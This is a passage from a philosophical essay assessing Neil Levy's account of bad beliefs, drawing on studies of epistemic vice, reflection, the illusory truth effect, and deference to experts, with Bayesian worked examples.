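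In *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021) first tested forty statements on 799 people. Half were worded so that agreeing was a sign of vice. The other half were statements such as "I enjoy gaining knowledge", where disagreeing was the sign. Both halves should have predicted belief in conspiracy theories about equally well, but the correlation was 0.64 for the first half and 0.22 for the second. Meyer and colleagues suspected a bias in how people answered, and kept only statements from the first half.

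That choice lets people who agree with whatever they read distort the results, because agreeing with a myth also counts as an error. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents answer honestly, and their vice and myth scores are uncorrelated and both average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The other ten agree with nearly everything and score 4.5 on both. The correlation across all 100 people will be about 0.63, even though vice has nothing to do with belief in myths. If the vice statements were worded the opposite way, the same ten people would seem unusually virtuous, and the correlation would be about −0.20.

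The actual figure for those statements was 0.22 (presumably with disagreement counted towards vice), so people who agree with everything can't account for the whole result. Consistent trolls might account for more of it, since they would also deny that they enjoy gaining knowledge. But trolls would make both halves of the questionnaire predict well, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.22 looks more like the result of carelessness than of trolling. Most likely, vice and false belief are connected, but much less closely than a correlation of 0.76 suggests.

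Other details of the Covid study are also reasons for caution. Meyer and colleagues were reassured that about 90 per cent of participants accepted two true statements about the disease, but people who agree with everything would accept those too. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), participants gave the claim that the United States gained independence in 1912 an average rating of 1.70, the same as the claim that 5G networks spread Covid. Some may not have known the date. Among the 288 participants without a bachelor's degree, the correlation between vice and the myths fell to 0.48, so vice scores accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation among them, compared with 58 per cent in the whole sample. More educated participants also accepted more myths, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

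Cassam has a different worry about self-reports, that some vices are "stealthy", or hidden from the people who have them. A closed-minded man may sincerely think he is open to persuasion. Meyer and Alfano, in *Fake news, conspiracy theorizing, and intellectual vice*, reply that in two further studies a simple questionnaire predicted how many fake news articles and conspiracy theories people accepted, so people must have some insight into their vices. This follows only if the questionnaire predicts false beliefs by measuring vice, which Levy questions.

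Somewhat better support comes from *Epistemic beliefs’ role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation* (2017), which measured people's views about knowledge. Americans who trusted their intuition about facts were more inclined to believe in conspiracies, while those who said beliefs must fit the evidence were less inclined. Respondents who agree with every survey statement would tend to mask this second result, because they would endorse both the need for evidence and the conspiracies. In most cases the pattern did not depend on political ideology.

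Even a real connection between a habit of thought and misinformed belief does not show where the habit came from. Mueller argues in *Bad Social Norms rather than Bad Believers* that communities have norms about how to form beliefs, such as "Do your own research!", and that people with bad beliefs are often just following them. A newcomer to such a community might become more rigid and more misinformed at the same time. Her rigidity would then appear on a questionnaire as a trait, even though she had learned it from other members.

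Millar (2021) points out in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility* that the Covid myths were also unusually implausible. Someone who would laugh at the claim about pepper might still believe more consequential claims, such as that vaccines are dangerous or that fraud decided an election. The study doesn't show whether curiosity and flexibility protect anyone against those beliefs.

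Williams argues that intellectual virtue helps, citing the success of "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting political events. Levy thinks they owe much of their success to techniques that anyone can learn, such as checking how often similar events have happened before. He adds that even superforecasters don't do very well in absolute terms, because politics is so hard to predict. He also suspects that people differ little in most intellectual virtues, and that these differences explain little about who gets things right. His one partial exception is arrogance, which he thinks has more to do with social status than with character.

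### Failing to stop and think

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand trace belief in fake news to a lack of reflection. They measure reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a puzzle of the same type, a racket and a ball cost $11 together, and the racket costs $10 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people immediately think of $1. The right answer is 50 cents, and anyone who checks the sum will see that $1 can't be correct.

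As Millar reports, Pennycook and Rand found in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019) that people who did better on the test were also better at telling accurate news stories from typical fake ones, whatever their politics. If people mainly used their reasoning to defend their own side, the better reasoners should have been more inclined to believe fake stories that suited their politics. People on both sides found a fake story more believable when it fitted their politics, but reflection still helped them tell fake stories from accurate ones.

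Later studies found similar results. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) found that people who took time to deliberate were better at recognizing false headlines and no less willing to believe true ones. In the Covid study, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between scores on a seven-question version of the reflection test and acceptance of the myths, so the test alone accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

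Part of that correlation may reflect how much attention people pay to the survey. Someone rushing through it for the money will get the puzzles wrong and also tick the boxes beside the headlines at random. The finding about deliberation is less open to this objection because it concerns what people do when they think for longer.

These results are a problem for a strong version of Levy's view. If someone can see that a headline is false after a few moments' thought, she already had the information she needed and didn't use it. Levy could reply that she had no reason to bother. He says much the same about an older experiment, denying that there is anything wrong with declining to think hard about "irrelevant nonsense". How someone rates a headline in a survey has very little effect on anything else. But people give headlines similarly little thought when they scroll past them at home, and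 they may remember some of what they read.

Millar objects more generally that reflection works by comparing a claim with what you already believe, so it can't help when you know nothing about the subject, and it may do harm if what you believe is false. Suppose Fay reads 100 false stories and 100 true ones. When she stops to think about a story, she rejects it if it clashes with her beliefs. She accepts all the others. The table shows what happens if she goes from checking half of the stories to checking all of them.

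| | Fay is well informed | Fay is misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| False stories that clash with her beliefs | 40 | 10 |
| True stories that clash with her beliefs | 4 | 30 |
| Extra false stories she rejects | 20 | 5 |
| Extra true stories she rejects | 2 | 15 |

Checking everything helps Fay a great deal if she is well informed and harms her if she isn't. Since reflection helped people of all political views in the experiments, most of them must have known enough to see through the stories. That isn't surprising for crude fake news, but it would be surprising if most people could see through false claims about the safety of a new vaccine, where they have no relevant knowledge to reflect on, or about climate change, if their trusted sources have misled them for years.

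Failure to reflect and polluted information therefore explain different errors. Failure to reflect is a good explanation of why someone with ordinary knowledge believes an absurd story, but it doesn't explain well why a thoughtful conservative who has heard the arguments about carbon dioxide for twenty years still rejects the scientists' conclusion.

### Automatic processes

Gadsby accepts that people's beliefs shift automatically in response to their surroundings, often too slightly for them to notice. But he thinks many of these shifts are not deference, because deference depends on trusting the source. His main example is the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes it more believable. Researchers have found the effect with false statements, implausible ones and conspiracy theories. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found it even for stories that went against people's politics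 or carried a warning from fact-checkers. Gadsby argues that if the effect were deference, it should disappear when a story clashes with people's politics, because the clash marks the source as an outsider they don't trust.

Levy accepts that the effect is real, since researchers he trusts have replicated it, but he counts familiarity as evidence.

If he is right about that, familiarity should still count as some evidence for a claim after a fact-checker's warning. Suppose that 60 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones feel familiar to you, so that familiarity should double your odds that a claim is true. Suppose also that the warning should divide those odds by five. If you start at a probability of 0.50, a warning alone should lower it to 0.17, but a warning on a familiar claim should lower it only to 0.29. A perfect Bayesian would therefore still show an effect of repetition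 after reading the warning, which gives her a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't explain why it feels familiar.

But if she knew that the claim felt familiar only because the experimenter had shown it to her ten minutes earlier, she should give its familiarity no weight. Gadsby suggests a test of this kind for default options, in which researchers would tell people that someone had picked the default at random. If the default still influenced them just as much, they could not have been treating it as a recommendation. Levy predicts that people would be discerning in such tests, though he leaves open whether the influence should disappear completely. In a similar experiment on repetition, researchers would tell participants that a computer had chosen at random which statements to repeat.

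Gadsby's second example is the theory, often called Spinozan after the philosopher Spinoza, that we automatically believe whatever we understand and reject it only afterwards, if we have the time and energy. The main evidence comes from Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), who showed people made-up definitions of supposed Hopi words and then told them whether each definition was true or false. Interrupting people at this point did not affect how well they later identified the true definitions, but it made them mistake more of the false ones for true.

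Gadsby argues that if the theory is right, people would believe even sentences from a random word generator, at least for a moment. They would be responding to language rather than to evidence, so the process would be arational. He adds that Levy expects people to defer more when they are distracted. If so, the interrupted participants should have given more attention to the experimenters' statement that a definition was false, but they gave it less.

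Levy has little confidence in these experiments. The samples were small, and psychologists at the time did not register their plans in advance, which made it easier to find patterns in noise. He says later research suggests people accept claims automatically, if they ever do, only when they know nothing about the subject and have no reason to care. The results are also less puzzling if the interruption made people forget the label. Someone who remembers a definition but not whether it was labelled false cannot defer to the label, and might reasonably guess that the definition was true, since most definitions people offer us are.

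The example that best suits Gadsby involves no testimony. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) assigned people to defend or prosecute an imaginary man named Harris, accused of embezzlement. Those assigned to defend him came to think better of his character and more often believed him innocent. Defending him only meant playing a game in which they pressed the space bar when a certain word appeared on the screen, so they had no arguments to prepare. The effect persisted when the researchers offered rewards for accuracy.

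It is hard to see what evidence about Harris these people could have been responding to. Levy grants that the effect may be arational, or outside the norms of rationality altogether, but says that most processes behind bad beliefs do respond to evidence. How much this concession weakens his view depends on how often people take sides before they know the facts. Gadsby suggests that someone who joins an online community for the jokes may begin to defend it, and then gradually adopt its members' beliefs. If this is common, many people could acquire false beliefs in a polluted environment without reasoning either well or badly.

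### Luck, control and blame

If Levy is right, it seems unfair to blame people for their bad beliefs. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023), in *What is left of irrationality?*, think he excuses people too readily, because deference is something they actively do. For example, a creationist in a science class knows who the recognized authority is and rejects it because of his values. Similarly, a left-leaning scientist who moves to a conservative town does not start thinking climate change is a hoax.

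People can therefore defer well or badly. A humble person takes seriously what she hears from people unlike herself, and a sociable one meets more people she can learn from. A person with a strong need to feel unique may reject a view because most people hold it. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio also describe how a person can sensibly handle a surprising claim by keeping it in mind for a while, noticing whether other people bring it up, and asking someone likely to know.

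Levy replies that the scientist brings the effects of her past environment with her. If she made friends in the town, he would expect her views to shift gradually, because the behaviour of people we respect is evidence. But she might also choose whether to make friends there, so this reply doesn't show that she had no control over her views.

Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio further object that Levy makes rationality a matter of luck. The Indigenous Americans who cooked corn with ash were right to follow custom without understanding it, while Europeans who followed their own customs got pellagra. Neither group could tell from its own perspective whether its custom was good. Levy accepts this. He says that those of us with reliable sources can explain why they are reliable, but that if we had been unlucky, we would have had an equally convincing explanation for trusting bad ones.

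This follows from Levy's premises only if people differ little in how well they choose their sources. Suppose a careful person has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the truth in a clean environment and a 30 per cent chance in a polluted one, while a careless person has chances of 85 and 15 per cent. Where people live then matters far more than how careful they are, so being right is largely a matter of luck. Yet a careless person in the polluted environment could double her chances by taking more care. His claim that being right is *largely* luck can therefore be true even if some people deserve criticism for how they formed their beliefs.

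Levy also argues that we can control what we do only in light of what we already believe. Those beliefs came from our surroundings and from earlier beliefs, which arose in the same way. He concludes that it is "not far from the truth" to say that beliefs happen to people. All we actively do is direct our attention and gather evidence, and our existing beliefs determine how we do both. He grants that this makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a belief, but he counts that as an advantage of his view.

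But this argument applies to nearly everything people do. A driver who doesn't look in his mirror also acts on beliefs he got from somewhere. So does a tobacco executive who decides to spread doubt about cancer. If the argument shows that the person who believed the executive is blameless, it shows that the executive is blameless too. Levy might welcome that result, since he has argued in another book, *Hard Luck*, that luck undermines moral responsibility in general. But then his conclusion about blame depends little on anything specific to bad beliefs, and a reader who thinks the driver is to blame has no reason to accept it.

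His account of bad beliefs supports a narrower excuse, that someone who responded well to her evidence did nothing wrong. This excuse doesn't cover the tobacco executive, and it doesn't require us to give up blaming people. But someone who ignored an obvious warning, or repeated a story she could have recognized as false with a moment's thought, needs some other excuse.

Millar proposes judging whether an excuse is good by what we can reasonably expect of people. He asks whether most social media users could adopt a method that would largely protect them from misinformation. He thinks it unreasonable to expect them to give up social media, and argues that the other methods would not do enough. People who read better newspapers still encounter falsehoods, nobody knows how to make rigid adults less rigid, and reflection filters out only claims that conflict with what people already know. He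 also argues that falsehoods can make people's opinions less accurate even when people don't believe the falsehoods.

This is a good reason not to blame people simply for having some false beliefs, but a weaker reason not to blame them for a particular one. Millar accepts that his methods would leave people with somewhat fewer false beliefs, and we often expect people to take easy precautions that offer only partial protection. For example, we would think badly of a driver who refused to wear a seat belt on the grounds that many people die wearing one.

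Some polluted environments are also easier to recognize than others. Gadsby gives the example of 4chan, an anonymous message board where several well-known conspiracy theories began. A notice at the top of one of its pages warned that "only a fool would take anything posted here as fact". A person needs no scientific training to understand that. An official-looking report from a body with a respectable name carries no such warning, so its readers have a much better excuse for believing it.

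Mueller mainly blames groups for bad beliefs, because their norms lead members astray. Whether a member is also to blame depends on whether she had the ability and resources to see that the norms were unreliable, and reason to consider how other people form their beliefs. For example, two hypothetical people, Grace and Henry, both refuse a vaccine. Grace grew up in a small community where everyone distrusts doctors and anyone who consults one loses friends. Henry is a nurse who joined an anti-vaccine group online last year, and he works every day with people who could answer his questions. They may hold the same belief for what seem to them the same reasons, but Henry could have checked it much more easily than Grace.

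## Is trust in the wrong authorities rational?

Grace and Henry both know that most doctors recommend the vaccine. Most people with a bad belief similarly know that most experts disagree with them. Young-earth creationists, who think the earth is only a few thousand years old, know that geologists and many people in their own towns and workplaces disagree with them. The philosopher Alex Worsnip based an objection on this fact in his 2022 review of *Bad Beliefs*. As Simpson and Handfield paraphrase it, a young-earth creationist's community, in one sense of the word, includes many people who think the earth is old. Levy therefore has to show that it is rational to side with fellow believers while knowing how many other people disagree, not just that it is rational to defer to one's community.

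He answers that fellow believers pass the checks for goodwill and competence that outsiders often fail. Levy (2026) applies this to politics in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* He thinks a rational person would defer to their party's leaders, because the leaders share their values and hold a position that is some evidence of competence.

This explains why a young-earther may give an outsider less weight than a friend, but small weights can add up. Suppose she has 20 friends who share her view, and she thinks each one's opinion should multiply the odds of a young earth by 1.5. She also knows of 200 outsiders who disagree, and she trusts them so little that she thinks each one's opinion should divide the odds by only 1.05. If all these people made up their minds independently, her friends' opinions would together multiply the odds by about 3,300, and the outsiders' would divide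 them by about 17,000. She should conclude that the earth is probably old.

She can avoid this by treating the outsiders as a single voice, because they all repeat what scientists say. Most of them do, but her friends may all be repeating one preacher. If she counts each group as one voice and starts from even odds, she should be only about 59 per cent confident that the earth is young. To be much more confident, she has to believe that the outsiders copy one another and her friends don't, or that the preacher is a far better source than the scientists. Levy could say that she reasons well from such a belief, but Worsnip could then ask what entitles her to it.

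### Simpson and Handfield's dilemma

Simpson and Handfield, who share Levy's preference for repairing the environment, compare bad beliefs with obesity. Cheap, unhealthy food explains the rise in obesity better than any decline in self-control does, so governments should change the food supply. But eating a lot of sugar is still unhealthy, and believing a podcaster over the scientists may still be irrational.

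One objection to Levy is that he counts too many beliefs as rational. On this reading of him, a young-earth creationist has good evidence for her belief simply because the authorities in her group endorse it. Almost any belief would pass that test, including those produced by groupthink.

On their reading, Levy justifies deference by its results, since copying lets each generation build on the knowledge of the last. They reply that only some deference has good results, and they cite one of his own examples. Levy used the explorers Burke and Wills to show the danger of relying on yourself. But the explorers relied on other people all the time, for instance for what they knew about navigation, and would not learn about food from people outside their own group. A young-earther who trusts her pastor and ignores geologists makes much the same mistake.

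Levy therefore needs some way to tell acceptable deference from groupthink. Simpson and Handfield find a candidate in his book. They call it modesty, the principle that people should not attempt intellectual tasks that are beyond them. Students can easily tell who is supposed to be an expert, but it is much harder to tell which of two experts is right. Simpson and Handfield imagine a student, Lia, whose biology professor tells her that the evidence supports evolution. Her philosophy professor tells her that biologists accept it through something rather like indoctrination. By this principle, Lia should not judge which of them understands the evidence better, but it gives her no other way to choose. If she sides with the professor she happens to prefer, she is guessing, just as she would be if she tried to work out the biology herself.

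Their main example is a follower of a doomsday cult. The leader is clever and charismatic, and teachers, lawyers and financial advisers all defer to him. He announces the date the world will end. The date passes, and he produces an explanation and a new date a year later. The follower, now slightly worried, asks another apparently credible person, who tells her she has joined a cult.

She ought to stop trusting the leader, and Simpson and Handfield think she can see this without checking his astronomy. He has the same signs of authority as before, but his story no longer makes sense. They think people make such judgements fairly often and fairly well. But virtue epistemologists, who want people to cultivate good intellectual character, recommend this sort of critical thinking. If Levy rules it out, he has to tell the follower to stay. If he allows it, he seems to agree with the virtue epistemologists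 about everything except emphasis.

Some of Levy's wording in the book suggests the first reading. Simpson and Handfield quote him recommending "relatively unquestioning deference to authoritative sources because they're authoritative". In the same passage he writes that, for a layperson faced with competing experts, dogmatism "remains a better strategy" than trying to work out which is more reliable.

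### Levy's reply

Levy answers that he judges rationality by a roughly Bayesian standard, not by results, so a person or a whole group can defer rationally and still be wrong. He says it is "true but irrelevant" that uncritical deference often turns out badly for groups.

Simpson and Handfield borrow a case from the philosopher Elise Woodard in which someone defers to a very reliable person in the hope of winning that person's love. The deference produces many true beliefs, but it hardly seems rational. This is a problem for anyone who judges deference by its results, but not for Levy's stated view, because the lover isn't treating the other person's word as evidence.

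Levy also denies that he recommends uncritical deference, or that people practise it, since he says they already filter what they hear through epistemic vigilance. He agrees that it would be foolish to trust people merely because they look like experts, and cites the US Department of Health and Human Services, where people far out of step with the scientific consensus have taken charge. In the 2026 article, he distinguishes institutions that have the job of informing the public, and that the press and the state treat as credible, from institutions that really are reliable. In good cases these are mostly the same institutions, but he calls the United States at present a "bad case".

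To a Republican voter, the new health officials may pass both of the checks Levy describes, since they hold high office and share her values. She could notice that most medical bodies disagree with them, but on Levy's account she may also have reason to discount those bodies. So it is hard to see how he can call trust in the officials irrational without saying the same about trust in the commentators who deny climate change. He can still consistently call trust in the officials misplaced.

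Levy rejects the charge that he is a virtue epistemologist. He replies that virtue epistemologists think the virtues take years of work and that few people may have them. He thinks people become discerning about sources in the ordinary course of growing up, and that great effort might make them very slightly better at it.

Levy agrees that the cult's follower should be critical, but he rejects the rule that she should heavily discount anyone who seems to make excuses after the event. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of making such an excuse when they began to talk of "climate change", because cold winters had contradicted the prediction of "global warming". A layperson who applied the rule might therefore reject climate science. Levy thinks that when we seem to have caught experts in a mistake, we should usually suspect that the mistake is ours, and should never overrule them without help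 from other people with expertise.

He could have answered more directly, because the follower does quite badly by his own standard. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure the leader is a true prophet. She thinks a true prophet would get a date wrong one time in ten, and a false one every time. By Bayes' rule, the first failure should lower her confidence to 66 per cent and a second to 16 per cent. The leader now explains that the prayers of the faithful have postponed the end. If she then decides that a true prophet's dates fail half the time, she can remain 90 per cent sure of him after the first failure. But a fraud would offer the same explanation just as readily, so it gives her no good reason to abandon her estimate of one in ten. By contrast, honest scientists might rename a phenomenon about as readily as dishonest ones, so the new name should hardly affect anyone's trust in them.

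The follower would be in a better position if she had always believed, like everyone around her, that true prophets get half their dates wrong. She could then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still conclude, after four failures, that her prophet was probably genuine.

### Beliefs too strange to be rational

Levy's critics could point to beliefs even odder than the cult's. QAnon is a conspiracy theory about Satanic child abuse at the highest levels of American government. Levy cites a 2020 poll in which half of Americans said they believed it or were unsure. Some conspiracy theorists have argued that the Covid pandemic was planned, on the grounds that "delta omicron" is an anagram of "media control". If people believe such things on evidence this weak, their vigilance can't be working very well.

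Levy replies that many of them don't believe it, and are either trolling or responding expressively. In the 2026 article, he describes a survey in which he and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six known conspiracy theories and one they had invented. The invented theory was that the Canadian military was secretly breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who said this was true endorsed an average of 4.08 of the other six theories, compared with 0.50 for people who rejected it. Of those who endorsed the raccoon theory, 56 per cent also said both that 5G networks spread the coronavirus and that the virus did not exist. Fewer than 2 per cent of the others did.

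These people probably didn't mean what they said, although some may just have been clicking without reading. But people who rejected the raccoons still endorsed, on average, one conspiracy theory for every two respondents, and presumably many of those endorsements were sincere. One of the six theories was that global warming is a hoax, which is close to Levy's main example of a bad belief. The survey therefore supports his case on the strangest beliefs, but much less on the ones his book is mostly about. It also doesn't help with the cult, because the follower believes what the leader tells her. Levy says that the few sincere believers in bizarre theories often belong to isolated communities or have built up a large body of apparent evidence.

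### Does Levy escape the dilemma?

He escapes the first half of it. He thinks people constantly check their sources for competence and goodwill, so he is not recommending blind trust, despite what he once wrote about dogmatism. But if rationality requires this filtering, learning that a young-earther got her belief from her pastor isn't enough to show that she is rational. We also need to know how well she filtered what she heard, for instance whether she ever wondered what her pastor knew about geology. Whether most bad believers are rational therefore depends on how well they filter.

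Levy's appeal to normal development only partly answers that question. Nearly everyone learns as a child to look before crossing the road, but some adults still step out without looking. Likewise, Henry has the ordinary ability to ask a doctor about the vaccine but hasn't used it.

There is also some doubt about how well people can detect deception. Mona Simion (2024), in *Disinformation, Politically Motivated Reasoning, and Knowledge Resistance*, points out that in decades of experiments people have detected lies only slightly more often than they would by chance. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) found that people did much better when they knew something about the situation, for example that money stopped disappearing from a bank whenever one employee went on holiday. Simion replies that anyone could draw the right conclusion from a clue like that, so we need not suppose that humans have special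 mechanisms for vigilance. She adds that, of the three experiments, the one that gave people the least information found no clear benefit.

This damages the theory of special mechanisms more than it damages Levy's conclusion. A person who uses ordinary evidence to spot a liar is still discerning. But people often have very little such evidence about the scientists and commentators they know only from television, who matter most for beliefs about the climate.

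The second half of the dilemma is harder to answer. Levy tells people to be slow to overrule experts and to ask someone knowledgeable before they do, which most virtue epistemologists would call humility. They and Levy seem to disagree less about what a good believer does than about how many people already do it and how much teaching can help the rest. This disagreement matters to anyone deciding how to spend an education budget, but a philosophical argument about rationality can't settle it.

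### Racist ideology and Mary Wollstonecraft

Dan Williams raises the problem that if it is rational to believe what the recognized authorities and most other people believe, then it must be rational for many people in a white supremacist society to be white supremacists, and dissenters would seem irrational. His example of a dissenter is Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer who rejected the view, widely held by educated people of her time, that women were less intelligent than men.

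In his response to the symposium, Levy says that these are "bullets I'm willing to bite", though he accepts the second only in part. He thinks extreme ideologies are often rational for ordinary people, given the evidence they have. They hear the ideology from everyone they trust, and may meet members of the oppressed group only as servants, who have to behave servilely. Oppression can also create evidence in its own favour. If a society denies people an education and crowds them into slums, a visitor will easily find some who are ignorant and dirty.

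That defence works better for some believers than for others. A slaveholder who whips anyone who answers back should expect obedience whatever his slaves are like, so their obedience is no evidence about their nature. He is well placed to know this because he punishes them himself. A child in a distant city who has only ever met polite servants may have no idea why they are polite. People who run an oppressive system therefore have much less claim to have been misled by it than people who merely grow up in it.

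Levy says that Wollstonecraft was in a rare position and could rationally give orthodox opinion less weight than most women could. He draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that segregation in the United States allowed black people to exchange and test ideas about their situation with others they had good reason to trust. White women found this harder because patriarchal ideology kept them apart. Levy adds that the oppressed are hard to convince that those who promote the ideology have their interests at heart. He therefore expects most dissent to come from the oppressed rather than from people who benefit from the ideology.

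This explanation is reasonable, but Levy could give it for anyone. Suppose two sisters grow up in the same slaveholding family, and only one comes to reject slavery. Levy could look through her life for a friend or a book that gave her different evidence, and would probably find one. Sullivan-Bissett (2022) has a similar worry in *Believing badly ain't so bad*, a largely sympathetic review of the book. Levy tells readers who have avoided bad beliefs that they owe this to their good networks, not to being clever. She calls the move neat "if a little convenient", and asks what a virtue epistemologist would have to produce to count as a counterexample. If someone with bad sources worked hard at her intellectual virtues and reached the truth, would Levy redescribe her success as good deference?

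Mills's comparison suggests how to make the claim easier to test. If dissent depends on having other people to test ideas with, it should be common in groups that an oppressive society separates from the majority but leaves together, and rare among people it isolates from one another. If historians found many isolated dissenters with no unusual evidence, that would count against Levy.

### Three standards of rationality

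Much of the disagreement arises because people use "rational" for different standards. Suppose a third person, Iris, refuses the same vaccine as Grace and Henry. She distrusts all doctors because one reminded her of a teacher she hated. Given that distrust, she is right to ignore doctors' advice. Henry has relied on his online group and never asked his colleagues, while Grace knows nobody who trusts doctors.

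| | Iris | Henry | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal fit the person's existing beliefs? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it fit the evidence the person has? | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Does it fit the evidence the person should have had? | No | No | Probably |

Bayes' rule alone requires people to meet only the standard in the top row. It governs how they revise their beliefs but puts little constraint on the beliefs they start with. Ann met this standard perfectly, even though she gave the scientists' warning almost no weight.

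It is not a demanding one. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, a mathematical paper, examines when a person who seems to break Bayes' rule could really be following it with an unusual view of the source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) represents partial trust by a mixture:

the source as the person sees it = τ × the source as described + (1 − τ) × some other way of producing reports

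Here τ is the person's degree of trust, between 0 and 1. Suppose a source that is right 90 per cent of the time reports a claim that someone had given a probability of 0.50. With full trust she should move to 0.90, but she moves only to 0.55. She may be ignoring good evidence, or she may be a perfect Bayesian with a τ of 0.2, who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the source would make this report 90 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true. We can't tell which from her response to one message, though the paper points out that we may be able to with further data.

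Simion thinks that a belief deserves little credit for fitting with one's existing beliefs. Someone who believes for no good reason that all vaccines are unsafe, and infers that the Covid vaccine is unsafe, has reasoned validly from a belief she shouldn't have. Simion also gives the example of a perfectly coherent Nazi, whom few of us would want to call perfectly rational. It might even be better if he were slightly less coherent.

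Levy could agree with her about Iris. He says bad believers respond appropriately to evidence, the standard in the table's second row, and Iris's memory of her teacher is not evidence about doctors. By the same standard, a climate sceptic's distrust of scientists must itself have come from evidence.

Simion's own standard is closer to the one in the bottom row. She compares the mind with the lungs, whose function is to take in easily available oxygen. Lungs that left most of the oxygen in the room would be malfunctioning, however well they dealt with the rest. She thinks a mind likewise malfunctions when it fails to take up easily available evidence. In her simplest example, an exhausted person looks straight at a table and fails to notice the cup on it. Henry's colleagues are rather like the cup, because they are a source of easily available evidence that he fails to take up.

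According to Simpson and Handfield, Worsnip noticed that Levy, in defining bad beliefs, seems to say both that they go against the available evidence and that the available evidence supports them. Distinguishing the evidence people have from the evidence they could easily get also removes this contradiction, but it raises Simion's question of why the believer didn't take up the evidence that was easy to get.

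### Misleading evidence and partial doubt

Simion's standard is stricter than Levy's, but she judges most people nearly as leniently. She thinks that real resistance to evidence is rare, and that people who reject what scientists say have more often met misleading evidence that justifies some doubt. In one of her examples, a woman lives among people who have an excellent record of telling her the truth, but nearly all of them mistakenly tell her that vaccines are unsafe. Simion thinks this gives the woman good reason to be less confident in the scientists.

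The woman's confidence may not need to fall far, since Simion allows that the word of laypeople may not outweigh that of experts. If the experts have made her 95 per cent sure that a vaccine is safe, and her neighbours' opinions together should divide the odds by 3, she should still be about 86 per cent sure. Evidence of this kind justifies hesitation, but not the confident denial that Levy wants to explain.

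People are justified in confidently denying what experts say only if they have a reason to distrust the experts, and Simion suspects that justified rejection most often arises this way. She mentions research on vaccine hesitancy in black and Caribbean communities in Britain, where a history of discrimination gives people grounds to doubt that the health service puts their interests first. Levy notes that distrust of official health advice is highest in groups with the worst health, some of which have suffered neglect or unethical experiments. These people may be mistaken about a particular vaccine, but their distrust has a basis in what doctors have done.

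### Where trust begins

If bad believers got their false beliefs about who is reliable from other people, we can ask why they trusted those people, and so on back to early childhood, when they trusted people without having checked anyone's credentials.

Anti-reductionists hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt, while reductionists hold that we also need evidence that the speaker is reliable. Simion argues that a woman whose neighbours are truthful is justified in believing them on either view, because she has no reason to doubt them and has seen how often they are right.

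Anti-reductionism allows a young-earther's child to believe her parents, which seems to suit Levy, but it equally allows her to believe a geologist. She needs a reason to trust one and distrust the other, and she usually gets it from her parents, who tell her not to listen to scientists. That reason would be poor if it rested only on her parents having spoken first. A Bayesian who receives the same messages in a different order ends up with the same beliefs, so a child whose views depend only on who spoke to her first is not reasoning as Levy says people do.

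Levy can reply that children have reasons to trust their parents besides having heard from them first. Parents look after their children and are usually right about everyday dangers such as hot stoves and strange dogs. This is excellent evidence that they mean well and know about such dangers, but weaker evidence that they know about geology. Children have many chances to notice this difference as they grow up.

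Reductionism makes it harder to justify the young-earther's trust in her pastor, because she has no independent evidence that he or she knows the age of the earth. But it also makes everyone else's trust harder to justify. Few people who accept climate science, for example, have checked how reliable climate scientists are, except by listening to other people they trust. Levy tells his readers that if they trusted those who reject the science, "things would look very different to you".

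Simpson and Handfield concede that most scientifically literate people are about as uncritical as most young-earthers, and would get a similar grade for rationality. They also think it can be reasonable to discount what someone says because he believes in lizard people, even though a young-earther discounts geologists in much the same way. They consider this permissible if one's own sources are reliable, but add that it is hard for people to tell whether they themselves are being reasonable or dogmatic.

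Levy, like Simpson and Handfield, thinks that ordinary believers in evolution and ordinary young-earthers form their beliefs in much the same way. Levy counts both groups as rational, while Simpson and Handfield think that neither has done enough to count as rational, at least when they defer uncritically. To count only the believers in evolution as rational, one would have to say that a person's rationality depends partly on whether her sources are in fact reliable, which she may have no way to find out. Levy attributes being right to luck, but rationality is supposed to be possible for unlucky people too.

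The comparison ignores that some people's distrust goes further beyond their evidence than others'. An American conservative has fair reason to be somewhat cautious about what academics say on political subjects, given the politics of most academics. But to justify discounting the scientists as heavily as she did, Ann would need reason to think they would raise the alarm almost regardless of what their instruments showed. She may well have heard this from people she trusts, but very few of them could have known whether it was true.

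## Can experiments tell biased reasoning from reasonable distrust?

Psychologists often explain distrust like Ann's as motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish to reach a conclusion biases their reasoning towards it. On this view, people look hard for flaws in evidence they dislike and barely examine evidence they like. Levy says the view is common among academics but rejects it.

It is hard to distinguish biased reasoning from reasonable distrust by experiment, because both can make people suspicious of evidence that contradicts their beliefs. A physicist who hears of a car that runs on water is right to look for a mistake, because the report contradicts much that she has good reason to believe. A conservative who has heard for years that climate scientists exaggerate could give the same reason for doubting a new study of warming.

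### The classic evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared murder rates within ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. Some students read that the first study found a deterrent effect and the second did not, and the rest read the reverse.

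Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was better done, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents said they were more against it. This last result depends on the students' own reports of change. Miller and colleagues (1993) got similar reports, but found little polarization when they measured attitudes directly.

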